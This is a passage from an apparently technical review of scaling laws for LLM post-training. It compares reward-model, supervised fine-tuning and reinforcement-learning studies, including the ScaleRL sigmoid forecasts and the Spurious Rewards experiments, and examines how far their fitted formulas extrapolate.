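Their explanation for the results on the subjective tests is that the model's style preferences drift away from the raters'. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82 percent of validation pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 percent of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer then rose steadily with more data, and the model's judgments depended less on length and formatting. Raters who like long, heavily formatted answers would disagree with the model more often as a result, even if it got better at judging content.

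To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how the two answers in each pair differed in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. They then predicted the raters' choices from these differences and the reward model's scores. If the raters' taste in style was hiding an improvement, the improvement should appear once the prediction accounts for that taste.

Correcting for style recovered part of the effect of model size. The 72-billion-parameter model now beat the 7-billion one on the crowdsourced and expert labels, though not on GPT-4's. The loss still didn't fall with more pairs, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. The expert labels fit their explanation especially poorly. Trained annotators produced those labels under written guidelines, and correcting for style barely changed the results, but more data didn't lower the loss there either. Style can therefore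 explain some of the missing benefit from size, but little of the missing benefit from data.

The raters' instructions may also affect the results, so a scaling law for subjective preference would have to specify whose preference it predicts. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers from a chat model, and an AI judge then rated the picks. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge only has to choose the better output, it did best at 0.6 million.

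Results also depend on which pairs are used, not just how many. Before the main runs, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, it scored 84.4 with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its own curated mixture outperformed every popular open preference dataset, as well as all of them combined.

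The variety of questions also matters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each, and on smaller datasets made by dropping either questions or solutions. At equal size, the datasets with more questions gave better reward models.

### A cleaner fit on a different task

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained much tidier curves by changing what the reward model learns. Their method, POLAR, takes two answers to a prompt from one language model and a third from another, and trains the reward model to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This stage needs no human labels, so the dataset can be as large as the budget allows. In a short second stage, the reward model learns from human rankings. During RL,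 it scores each new answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

They trained five models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted two power laws to the validation loss:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

N is the number of parameters, and C is the training compute, used in the best proportions. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 9 percent, and increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by about 8 percent. The R² values are 0.989 and 0.991, but they measure the fit to the same five models used to estimate the curves, with no larger model held out as a test.

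The results differ from WorldPM's partly because Dou and colleagues measured loss on the task they trained for, while Wang and colleagues measured WorldPM's loss on tests built by others. WorldPM's training loss also fell smoothly, apart from one sudden drop.

Dou and colleagues also trained POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters for practical use. If the size formula still holds at these sizes, the larger one should have about 6 percent less loss. The two performed about the same on tests of human preference. The larger one was the better reward model for RL, but its advantage depended on the policy being trained. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, the advantage was 3.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, and about 0.6 for two other models. A forecast of the reward model's loss would therefore not have predicted the result of RL with it.

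### Supervised fine-tuning and the form of the law

SFT should be the easiest stage to fit, because it uses the same loss as pretraining. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, built an early grid at Google. They pretrained their own models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, one set on English and German text and another on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned these models to translate or summarize. One method updated every parameter. Two cheaper methods left the original parameters frozen: LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial inputs. Their formula is

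L(X, D) = A/(X^α · D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is one other quantity, such as model size or the number of pretraining tokens. In the pretraining law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the terms for size and data are added, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In the fine-tuning law, the two terms are multiplied, so extra data removes the same share of the loss above the floor E at every size, which is a smaller amount for a larger model.

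Zhang and colleagues compared the two forms on held-out results, each averaged over three runs. For English–German translation with model size as X, the multiplicative form had an average error of 0.0048 and the additive form 0.0079. With pretraining tokens as X, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0068 and 0.0069. These results modestly favor the multiplicative form, but they test only short extrapolations. The held-out 16-billion-parameter model was twice the size of the largest fitted one, and the held-out datasets were at most 25 percent larger than those in the fits.

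One of the formula's forecasts for 16 billion parameters, on English–Chinese translation, was badly off, especially for LoRA and prompt tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of model sizes in the fit and the base model, whose pretraining had been unstable and whose pretraining loss was also off its trend. If the base model was at fault, the formula failed because it used parameter count to measure the base model's quality.

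The best method also depended on the task and the amount of data. Updating every parameter gained more from extra data than the frozen-model methods did, so the fitted curves crossed. LoRA or prompt tuning worked better with a few thousand examples, while updating every parameter worked better with millions. The crossing point varied so much between tasks that knowing it for one task was little use for another.

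### Regular trends without a single law

O'Neill and colleagues, at the company Baseten, ran a newer and denser grid of experiments on six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models from 1 to 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets from customers' production tasks, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning and varying the learning rate and batch size. Every run in this main grid made one pass through 5,000 examples. Of 1,008 planned runs, the analysis includes only the 970 that ended with a lower validation loss than the untuned model. The data was unusually clean because a model had revised each example until it passed the customer's evaluation.

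Part of their case against a single law is that the datasets differ by a factor of about 20 in answer tokens per example, so 5,000 examples can mean very different amounts of text. An exponent fitted to the number of examples may therefore differ from one fitted to the number of tokens, and the experiments couldn't separate the two within a dataset. The choice of dataset explained 56 to 87 percent of the variation in final loss.

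Within each dataset, size had a regular effect. O'Neill and colleagues fitted

L(N) = L∞ + A/N^α

to the six Qwen3 models, where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model. The exponent α was 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning, with wide uncertainty because each curve has three constants and only six points.

They checked the curves on three other Qwen3 models, with about 30, 80 and 235 billion total parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it wasn't obvious which size to put into the formula. The geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts (about 72 billion for the largest model) worked best, with an average error of 0.016 to 0.022 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. They chose it by comparing three options on these same models, so the check was not a blind forecast. The typical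 gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning shrank from 0.008 nats at the smallest size to 0.003 at 32 billion parameters. The errors are larger than that gap, so the curve captures the effect of size but is too coarse to choose between the two methods.

The effect of data was also regular, but it differed between datasets. O'Neill and colleagues trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the examples lowered the loss by about 20 percent on one dataset and 8 percent on another, and these percentages hardly changed with model size. This fits the multiplicative form of Zhang and colleagues. If the loss floor is negligible, it implies a data exponent of about 0.20 for the first dataset and 0.08 for the second. A developer could measure how much additional data lowers the loss on a small model and expect a similar percentage on a somewhat larger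 one, but would have to measure it again for a new dataset.

Their finding that generalized best is about a hyperparameter rather than an outcome. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both model families. It was also best in 13 of 16 settings for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that was not used in the fit.

Even a perfect law for validation loss would predict quality only under limited conditions. With the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed, runs with lower loss generally did better on the customers' evaluations. This did not hold across model families. Llama models sometimes had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but did worse on the evaluations. It also did not hold as training continued. Validation loss was lowest after about two passes through the 5,000 examples and then rose, while scores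 on the trained task held steady or improved through eight passes. General instruction-following often got worse over the same period. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter model followed 73 percent of instructions correctly after two passes and 34 percent after eight.

### Weak returns in early RL experiments

In the first large grid of RL experiments, larger policies gained less from training. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained policies of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters against learned reward models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank as policies grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model's size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

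Other ways of using more compute also soon stopped helping much. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 16 added 0.7 points on average with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and only 0.1 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Even with a collection of more than 200,000 prompts, most of the improvement came early in the run. After that, the reward kept rising while the test scores barely moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that increasing the share of newly collected prompts from 10 to 50 percent lowered overall performance.

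Hou and colleagues did not fit a formula. They concluded that this kind of RL scales less efficiently than pretraining, and suspected that errors in the reward models were limiting it. Later experiments could avoid that problem by using tasks with checkable answers.

### A slope that depends on model size

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 math problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. They trained both base models and versions that had already learned to follow instructions, and ran each configuration three times. They kept the algorithm, learning rate, batch size and order of problems (easy to hard) the same throughout.

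Their outcome, L, is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They call it test loss, but it is an error rate. The formula is

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

X is either compute or the number of training problems. On logarithmic axes, each model follows a straight line. E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N), which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, sets how steeply the error falls. As models grow, k approaches the limit K_max, and k is half of K_max when N equals N₀.

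For the base models, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion with compute as X. Those constants imply the following:

| Model size | k | Fall in error rate from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B (forecast) | 0.122 | 25% |
| Infinitely large | 0.152 | 30% |

The forecast slope for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched the slope in its actual training. A separate fit to the early part of the runs implies a k of 0.114, or a fall of 23 percent instead of 25. This is the best evidence so far that RL on language models follows a regular pattern across model sizes.

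The forecast covers only the slope, however. Tan and colleagues give no formula for how E(N) changes with size, so the height of the 72-billion-parameter model's line has to come from that model's own results. Someone with only the smaller models could predict how much a tenfold increase in compute would reduce the error rate, but not the error rate itself. The reported R² values, all above 0.99, don't show that the height can be predicted. Each one covers all sizes together, and much of the variation is probably the difference in height between models, which the formula doesn't have to predict.

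The slowdown in the growth of k is credible, but its limit is an extrapolation. The formula levels off whatever the data, so it can't by itself show that learning efficiency has a limit. The evidence for a slowdown is that the measured slope rose less between 32 and 72 billion parameters than the earlier trend would suggest, and 72 billion is the only size above 32 billion. The estimates of N₀ also vary with the part of the data used for the fit. With compute as X, they range from 13 to 17 billion for the base models and from 17 to 28 billion for the instruction-tuned ones.

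Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better at every compute budget. At small budgets, however, the 32-billion model beat the 72-billion one because it used less compute per training step and could take more steps. The 72-billion model overtook it as the budget grew, and also did better when both trained on the same number of problems. The best size therefore depends on whether compute or data is scarce.

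A straight line on these axes has no floor above zero error, so it can't describe a run that levels off early. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same data well with an S-shaped curve that does have a floor. To extend that curve to the 72-billion-parameter model, they had to take two of its constants from that model's own run. The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted to long RL runs also levels off, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes it as a law for a fixed model, with no term for size.

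### How the newer results fit with the older ones

Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from RL, while Tan and colleagues found that larger ones learned more efficiently. Part of the conflict may come from how gains are measured. A strong model has fewer errors left, so it can gain fewer points while removing the same share of its errors.

A higher starting score probably doesn't fully explain why the 200-billion-parameter policy gained less. The 9-billion-parameter policy of Hou and colleagues started at about 32 percent on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5 percent of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71 percent for that gain to remove the same share. That seems too high for a model of that kind on those tests in 2024.

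The reward is another likely cause. Tan and colleagues used an exact check instead of a learned reward model, which removed the errors that Hou and colleagues suspected, and the returns looked better. But the two studies also used different base models, prompts and training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect. Tan and colleagues also tested a narrower kind of success. Their models improved on other math tests, but hardly at all on code and science questions, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

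"More data" also meant different things in RL and SFT. In RL, Tan and colleagues could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times with no significant loss of performance, as long as the total number of problems the model attempted, counting repeats, stayed the same. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted. In SFT, O'Neill and colleagues found that 10,000 fresh examples beat repeated passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, with 16 percent lower loss on average. This is probably because in RL the model writes new answers each time it sees a problem, while in SFT it sees the same answer again. A data exponent measured in one stage therefore can't be used for the other.

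### How far the grids reach

The forecasts across model size all covered short distances:

| Study | Sizes in the fit | Largest model forecast | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | no formula across sizes | none | none |
| Dou and colleagues | 50M to 1B | none | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1B to 8B | 16B | 2 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 0.6B to 32B | 235B mixture, counted as 72B | about 2.2 |
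| Tan and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | 72B, slope only | about 2.2 |

Researchers have extrapolated further in RL outside language models. Zheng and colleagues forecast results in two game environments at up to 100 times the compute of the fitted runs. Elo scores, which rate players from their results against one another, were much more predictable than the average reward per game, so they had to choose the measure carefully. In one of the games, the best model size for a given compute budget didn't always rise with the budget, even though the overall trend was smooth.

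Each fit on language models also describes one model family trained with one recipe. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods and two sets of base models, but fitted new constants for each combination of method and task. In the few cases where researchers changed a condition, the constants changed too. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced their default learning rate with the best one for each model, keeping the models and data the same, the exponent for full fine-tuning on one dataset dropped from 0.51 to 0.33. Tan and colleagues used a single learning rate for models whose sizes spanned a factor of 144, so k(N) may partly reflect how well that rate suited each size. In another experiment, they found that the best number of answers per problem depended on the compute budget, so choosing a different number could change the slope.

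Their most informative test repeated the experiment with a second family, Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted with R² above 0.99. They conclude that the training process, not the particular architecture, governs how RL scales. The fitted constants support a weaker conclusion, because they differ between the two families. For the instruction-tuned models, they imply that ten times the compute removes about 21 percent of the errors of a 72-billion Qwen model, but only 14 to 16 percent of those of a 70-billion Llama model. Applying the law fitted on Qwen to Llama would therefore have overestimated the gains from RL.

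At most, these grids show that the outcome changes predictably with model size or amount of data as long as the model family, data mixture and recipe stay the same. A developer who changes one of these can try the same formula again, but needs new runs to find its constants.

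## Forecasting the rest of a reinforcement learning run from its start

A developer who has already chosen a base model and a dataset can plan a long RL run by forecasting the rest of it from its early results, without a scaling law across model sizes. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out when such forecasts succeed, in a study usually called ScaleRL after the training recipe it produced. Both sides of the dispute over post-training scaling laws can cite the study, because the forecasts were accurate for stable recipes but changing a single setting could change the constants behind them.

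### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

The formula for the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The pass rate is the average share of correct answers on problems kept out of training. R₀ is its value before RL and A is its ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the run can gain. The rest of the formula gives the share of that gain achieved so far, which is one half when C equals C_mid. B sets the steepness of the curve. The ratio of achieved gain to remaining gain is (C/C_mid)^B, so each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^B.

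Suppose a model starts at 0.30, its ceiling is 0.60, C_mid is 2,500 GPU-hours and B is 2. Each doubling then multiplies the ratio by four:

| GPU-hours | Share of the gain achieved | Pass rate | Power law with the same constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 20% | 0.360 | −0.600 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 0.540 | 0.525 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| 20,000 | 98% | 0.595 | 0.595 |

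The run makes half of its gain in the first 2,500 GPU-hours and nearly all the rest in the next 17,500. A sets a run's ceiling, and C_mid and B determine how quickly the run approaches it. A recipe that improves slowly can therefore overtake a faster one, so Khatri and colleagues advise choosing recipes for a high A first and for speed second.

The last column uses a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, of the form R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The sigmoid approaches this formula at high compute, with D equal to (A − R₀) · C_mid^B, and the two columns nearly agree by 10,000 GPU-hours. At 1,250 hours, however, the power law gives a negative pass rate, which is impossible. Fitting it therefore requires discarding the early part of the run, even though RL runs already produce few measurements (about 75 in the longest run in the study).

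On that run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead lowered the estimate to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run leveled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which is too late to help someone decide whether to train that long.

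Even with the sigmoid, the team usually left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly during this period before it settles onto the S-curve. Less stable recipes also tended to plateau too soon or fluctuate then. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, chosen because a later one left too few measurements and an earlier one included too much noise. The cutoff hardly mattered for the longest run, where a fit to all the data up to 50,000 hours still gave 0.645 and a fit to the entire run gave 0.655.

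Estimating three constants at once was difficult, so the team searched over a grid. They tried every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, paired each with 100 values of C_mid, found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. The grid excluded a ceiling of 1.0, but that didn't determine the outcome of the comparison with the power law, because the sigmoid's estimated ceiling was well inside the permitted range.

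### How the experiments worked

Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already had SFT on worked reasoning. The problems came from Polaris-53K, an open collection of about 53,000 math problems, and a program checked each final answer. In the standard setup, each update used a batch of 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 problems. An answer could be up to about 14,000 tokens long, with most of them for reasoning.

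The team set aside 1,000 of the problems for validation. Every 100 updates, the model wrote 16 answers to each, and the share of correct answers became one point on the curve. Longer runs made more passes through the same training problems.

The team first changed one part of a baseline recipe at a time, training for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because the baseline became unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Finally, they trained ScaleRL for much longer, with larger batches, longer answers, a second domain and a bigger model, the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout (17 billion active parameters).

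### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, the team fitted the curve to the first part of a run, extended it and compared it with what happened next. The later measurements stayed close to the curve each time. The table adds how much of the total gain each run had achieved, calculated from the published constants:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked at | Fitted ceiling | Gain achieved by the end of the fit | Gain achieved by the check |
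|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, batch of 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B, batch of 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

The forecasts extended to two to three times the compute used for fitting. Interconnects describes the method as predicting a run from its first quarter, but these fits used the first 36 to 50 percent of the run.

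The last two columns show that the result is less impressive than "100,000 GPU-hours" suggests. The models had already made about nine-tenths of their eventual gain when the forecasts began. Even if the 8-billion model had started from a pass rate of zero, its fitted curve could rise by only about 0.03 between 50,000 and 100,000 hours. Scout's could rise by just under 0.06 between 16,000 and 45,000. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by no more than these amounts. The tests show that these runs neither collapsed nor kept climbing at their earlier rate, which is useful to know before paying for another 50,000 hours, but they don't show that anyone can forecast the steep part of the curve from the part before it.

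The team repeated the standard ScaleRL run three times to see how much the constants vary by chance. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted ±0.02 as their margin of error. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore have ceilings 0.03 apart by chance. The 0.035 difference between the two batch sizes in the table is only slightly larger than that, though some differences between recipes are much larger.

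Other groups have since used the same curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted it to runs of a different model, Qwen3-14B. Forecasts to nearly twice the fitted compute were reliable on math tests but less so on coding and planning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the curve to the cumulative share of training problems solved by a system that learns to prove theorems. Those fits stayed stable when the last 10 to 30 percent of the data was removed, and dropping half of the points at random changed the estimated ceiling by 1.1 percent. The team still treats the estimated ceiling as an extra measure rather than a substitute for long runs, because the true ceiling can't be observed.

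### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

In the first stage of the study, the fitted ceiling differed between recipes, even with the same model and the same problems. If RL only brought out what the base model could already do, one might instead expect every reasonable recipe to reach the same ceiling, though at different speeds.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects on the fitted ceiling. RL systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both programs hold the same parameters but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences distort the update, which depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Most of the distortion arises in the model's last layer, which produces the logits, the scores that become token probabilities. Computing this layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs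 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Two newer losses, GSPO and CISPO, also gave much higher fitted ceilings than the baseline's loss, which came from DAPO, a popular RL recipe. DAPO's loss stops rewarding an update once it has raised a token's probability by a set proportion. GSPO applies the limit to whole answers instead of tokens. CISPO limits how much weight a token can get but still learns from every token.

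With the DAPO loss, the exact limit also changed the ceiling, which fell from 0.530 at a limit of 0.26 to 0.480 at 0.27 in the plots of Khatri and colleagues. A law that depended on such a small difference would be of little practical use, since few people would think to record it. Some of the drop may be chance, because the margin of ±0.02 comes from repeats of ScaleRL, and repeats of a less stable recipe could easily vary more. CISPO was far less sensitive to the limit, and values of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same result.

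A ceiling in this sense depends on the base model, dataset and recipe together, so a better recipe can raise it. In their conference talk, Khatri and colleagues warned that longer training can't make up for a recipe's low ceiling. When they ran versions of the published recipes from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax on their own model, ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61.

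Differences in the ceiling also make curves cross, so that the run that leads early ends up behind. The clearest case is batch size. A batch of 768 had a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.610, compared with 10,909 GPU-hours and 0.645 for a batch of 2,048. The smaller batch learns faster per GPU-hour, but according to the published constants, the larger one overtakes it at between about 21,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours for any shared starting pass rate from 0.5 down to zero. Someone who compared the two at 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of the second-stage runs, would have picked the smaller batch.

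Allowing longer answers had a similar effect. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the early gains, moving C_mid to 11,272 GPU-hours, but lifted the ceiling to 0.645. The number of answers per problem mattered less. When the team tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per problem, with the total per update fixed, the ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, about the spread that repeated runs of a single recipe would produce.

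The crossings are a good reason to compare fitted curves instead of current scores, provided that the curves are reliable, which is uncertain in the first stage. A thousand updates took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so excluding the first 1,500 hours of a 4,000-hour run leaves roughly 17 measurements to determine three constants. Some of the better variants ran longer, to 6,000 or 7,000 hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that its own runs were too short to determine the ceiling and used a log-linear law instead.

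### The same choices inside a good recipe

The second stage suggests that a choice's effect on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. Starting from the full ScaleRL recipe, the team replaced seven components one at a time, including the loss, the 32-bit logits and the way the system schedules writing and training. They trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings were all within about 0.02 of each other. Going back to lower precision, which had lowered the ceiling by 0.09 in the first stage, now made little difference.

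The components mostly affected speed. To compare speeds, the team refitted the curves with the same ceiling for every version, the average of their separate estimates. ScaleRL had the highest B, at 2.01. With the DAPO loss, B was 1.77, so each doubling of compute multiplied the ratio of achieved to remaining gain by about 3.4 instead of 4.0.

This result is encouraging for optimists about scaling laws, because if most competent recipes share a ceiling, a developer has less to get right and the remaining differences are in how much compute each recipe needs. But some choices did lower the ceiling in the first stage, and the two stages together suggest that the effect of a choice depends on the choices around it. Khatri and colleagues say that 32-bit logits help DAPO-style losses greatly by reducing numerical instability. ScaleRL uses a more robust loss, so the extra precision had less instability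 to correct on the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the low ceilings in the first stage may therefore reflect numerical problems more than a lasting limit on what the recipe could achieve.

Which choices looked redundant also depended on the model. Removing the 32-bit logits from ScaleRL hurt performance on Scout. The team argues, partly from this result, against leaving most of these settings at their defaults. They kept all the components because one that adds nothing in one setup can, they argue, prevent a failure in another.

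The paper is not quite consistent about which choices raise the ceiling and which mainly add speed. PipelineRL, for example, keeps the processors busy by sending new parameters to the answer-writing program before it has finished its current answers. The abstract lists this kind of choice among those that mainly change efficiency, and the main comparison found similar ceilings with and without it, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that move the ceiling. The abstract also counts the choice of which problems to repeat as a matter of efficiency, yet dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90 percent of the time raised the ceiling in the first stage. With an error margin of 0.02 and a single run for most variants, small effects on the ceiling are hard to distinguish from no effect.

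### Runs that left the curve

The forecasts worked for recipes that stayed stable, but many recipes didn't. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000. GSPO sometimes diverged mid-training, and its pass rate dropped suddenly. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout kept failing after repeated restarts. A sigmoid only rises, so it can't describe these failures.

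Anyone using the formula therefore has to judge separately whether the run will remain stable. The team's best warning sign was the share of answers that hit the length limit before finishing. With the standard batch size, runs in which 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off usually got worse and did not recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5 percent for over 90 percent of training on the 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2 percent throughout on Scout. Longer answer limits and larger models both seemed to help.

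A healthy curve isn't much reassurance on its own. In the talk *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal (2026) calls the mismatch between the two programs a "silent killer" because training looks fine until it suddenly fails. The mismatch is worse in large mixture-of-experts models. For some tokens, the two programs' probabilities differ by as much as 0.4. Rishabh Agarwal co-authored the ScaleRL study and now works at Periodic Labs, a company that applies RL to laboratory science. Agarwal's team still uses the sigmoid on all its RL runs to judge whether more compute will help or whether a run has reached its ceiling and needs a different approach.

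Unstable recipes are a more serious problem for the scaling-law claim than noisy ones. More measurements would reduce noise, but a run can fail at 3,500 hours without any sign of trouble in the first 3,000 hours of its pass-rate curve. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their main aim was to find recipes that scale predictably, not to predict the performance of every recipe. Because predictability was one of their criteria for a good recipe, ScaleRL's smooth curves are partly a result of selection. The recipe's success therefore can't show how predictable RL is in general, though that is no reason to avoid using it.

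### One model, one dataset and one kind of test

The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Scout reached a ceiling of 0.710, well above that of the 8-billion-parameter model, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. But the formula doesn't connect the two models, so the team had to fit Scout's curve to Scout's own run. They leave laws that include model size, pretraining compute and the amount of RL data to future work.

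The validation problems are also a narrow test, because they come from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues defend this by comparing it to pretraining, where researchers usually measure loss on held-out text of the same kind. They also tested the models on the 2024 AIME problems, where scores rose steadily during the long runs. The changes that improved validation most, such as a larger model or longer answers, tended to improve results on other tests too.

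In runs with smaller batches, however, scores on outside tests stalled early while the validation pass rate kept rising. The model may have been learning habits that help with Polaris problems in particular, which would also help on the validation problems. A developer watching only the fitted curve would have missed the stall. Runs with larger batches avoided it.

Khatri and colleagues considered entropy as a possible explanation. Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are, and some researchers use it to judge how much the model is still exploring. The runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, although the larger batch did much better on outside tests throughout. No one could have predicted the stall from entropy. Khatri and colleagues also found that validation and outside scores generally rise together, but they did not try to predict the outside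 scores, and they say that a full account of generalization is beyond their study.

For a check beyond math, they trained one model on math and code together and fitted a separate curve to each:

| Curve | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math only | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Math, in the joint run | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Code, in the joint run | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

The math and code curves both predicted the later part of the joint run well. Adding code changed the math ceiling by less than the margin of error, so there's no sign that the two subjects interfered much. The code curve reaches half of its gain sooner than the math curve, but because its B is much lower, it needs about 12,600 GPU-hours to reach 90 percent, compared with about 8,500 for math. A run can therefore be close to its ceiling in one subject and still have much to gain in another.

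Khatri and colleagues call the joint result preliminary and suggest testing other mixtures. Interconnects also calls for repeating the experiment on different data, and expresses doubt that problems like those in Polaris are hard enough. It reports from experience that 8-billion-parameter models can solve most of them after simple SFT on worked reasoning, so training stronger base models may use up the useful problems before the available compute.

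## Experiments that change the base model or the training data

Each of the RL forecasts above used a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems. The strongest evidence against a general law for post-training comes from studies that change the base model or the data while keeping model size and the amount of training roughly constant.

Changing the base model or the training data is a bigger problem for a scaling law if it alters the shape of the curve than if it alters only the coefficients. When Tan and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama, only the coefficients of their formula changed. That is compatible with a conditional law, one that holds for a given base model, data mixture and recipe. But if one model keeps improving while another improves and then collapses, refitting the coefficients won't make the first model's formula fit the second. The effect can also change sign, so that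 the same training makes one model better and another worse. A developer who had seen only the first model would then be wrong about whether to train the second at all.

### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept the training setup constant and changed only the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized for math, with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL algorithm. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. After 300 steps, it had gained the following:

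| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though the flips contained no information about the problems. Changing the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also worked, though at different speeds.

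When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, the same rewards had quite different effects on other model families. Rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random barely helped the Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers.

This is a change of sign, but with rewards that nobody would choose for a real model. The result matters for scaling laws mainly because it casts doubt on what a smooth curve measures. If a Qwen model can get most of its gain without information about which answers are right, the slope and ceiling of its curve may describe how easily training brings out something already in the model, which another model of the same size might lack.

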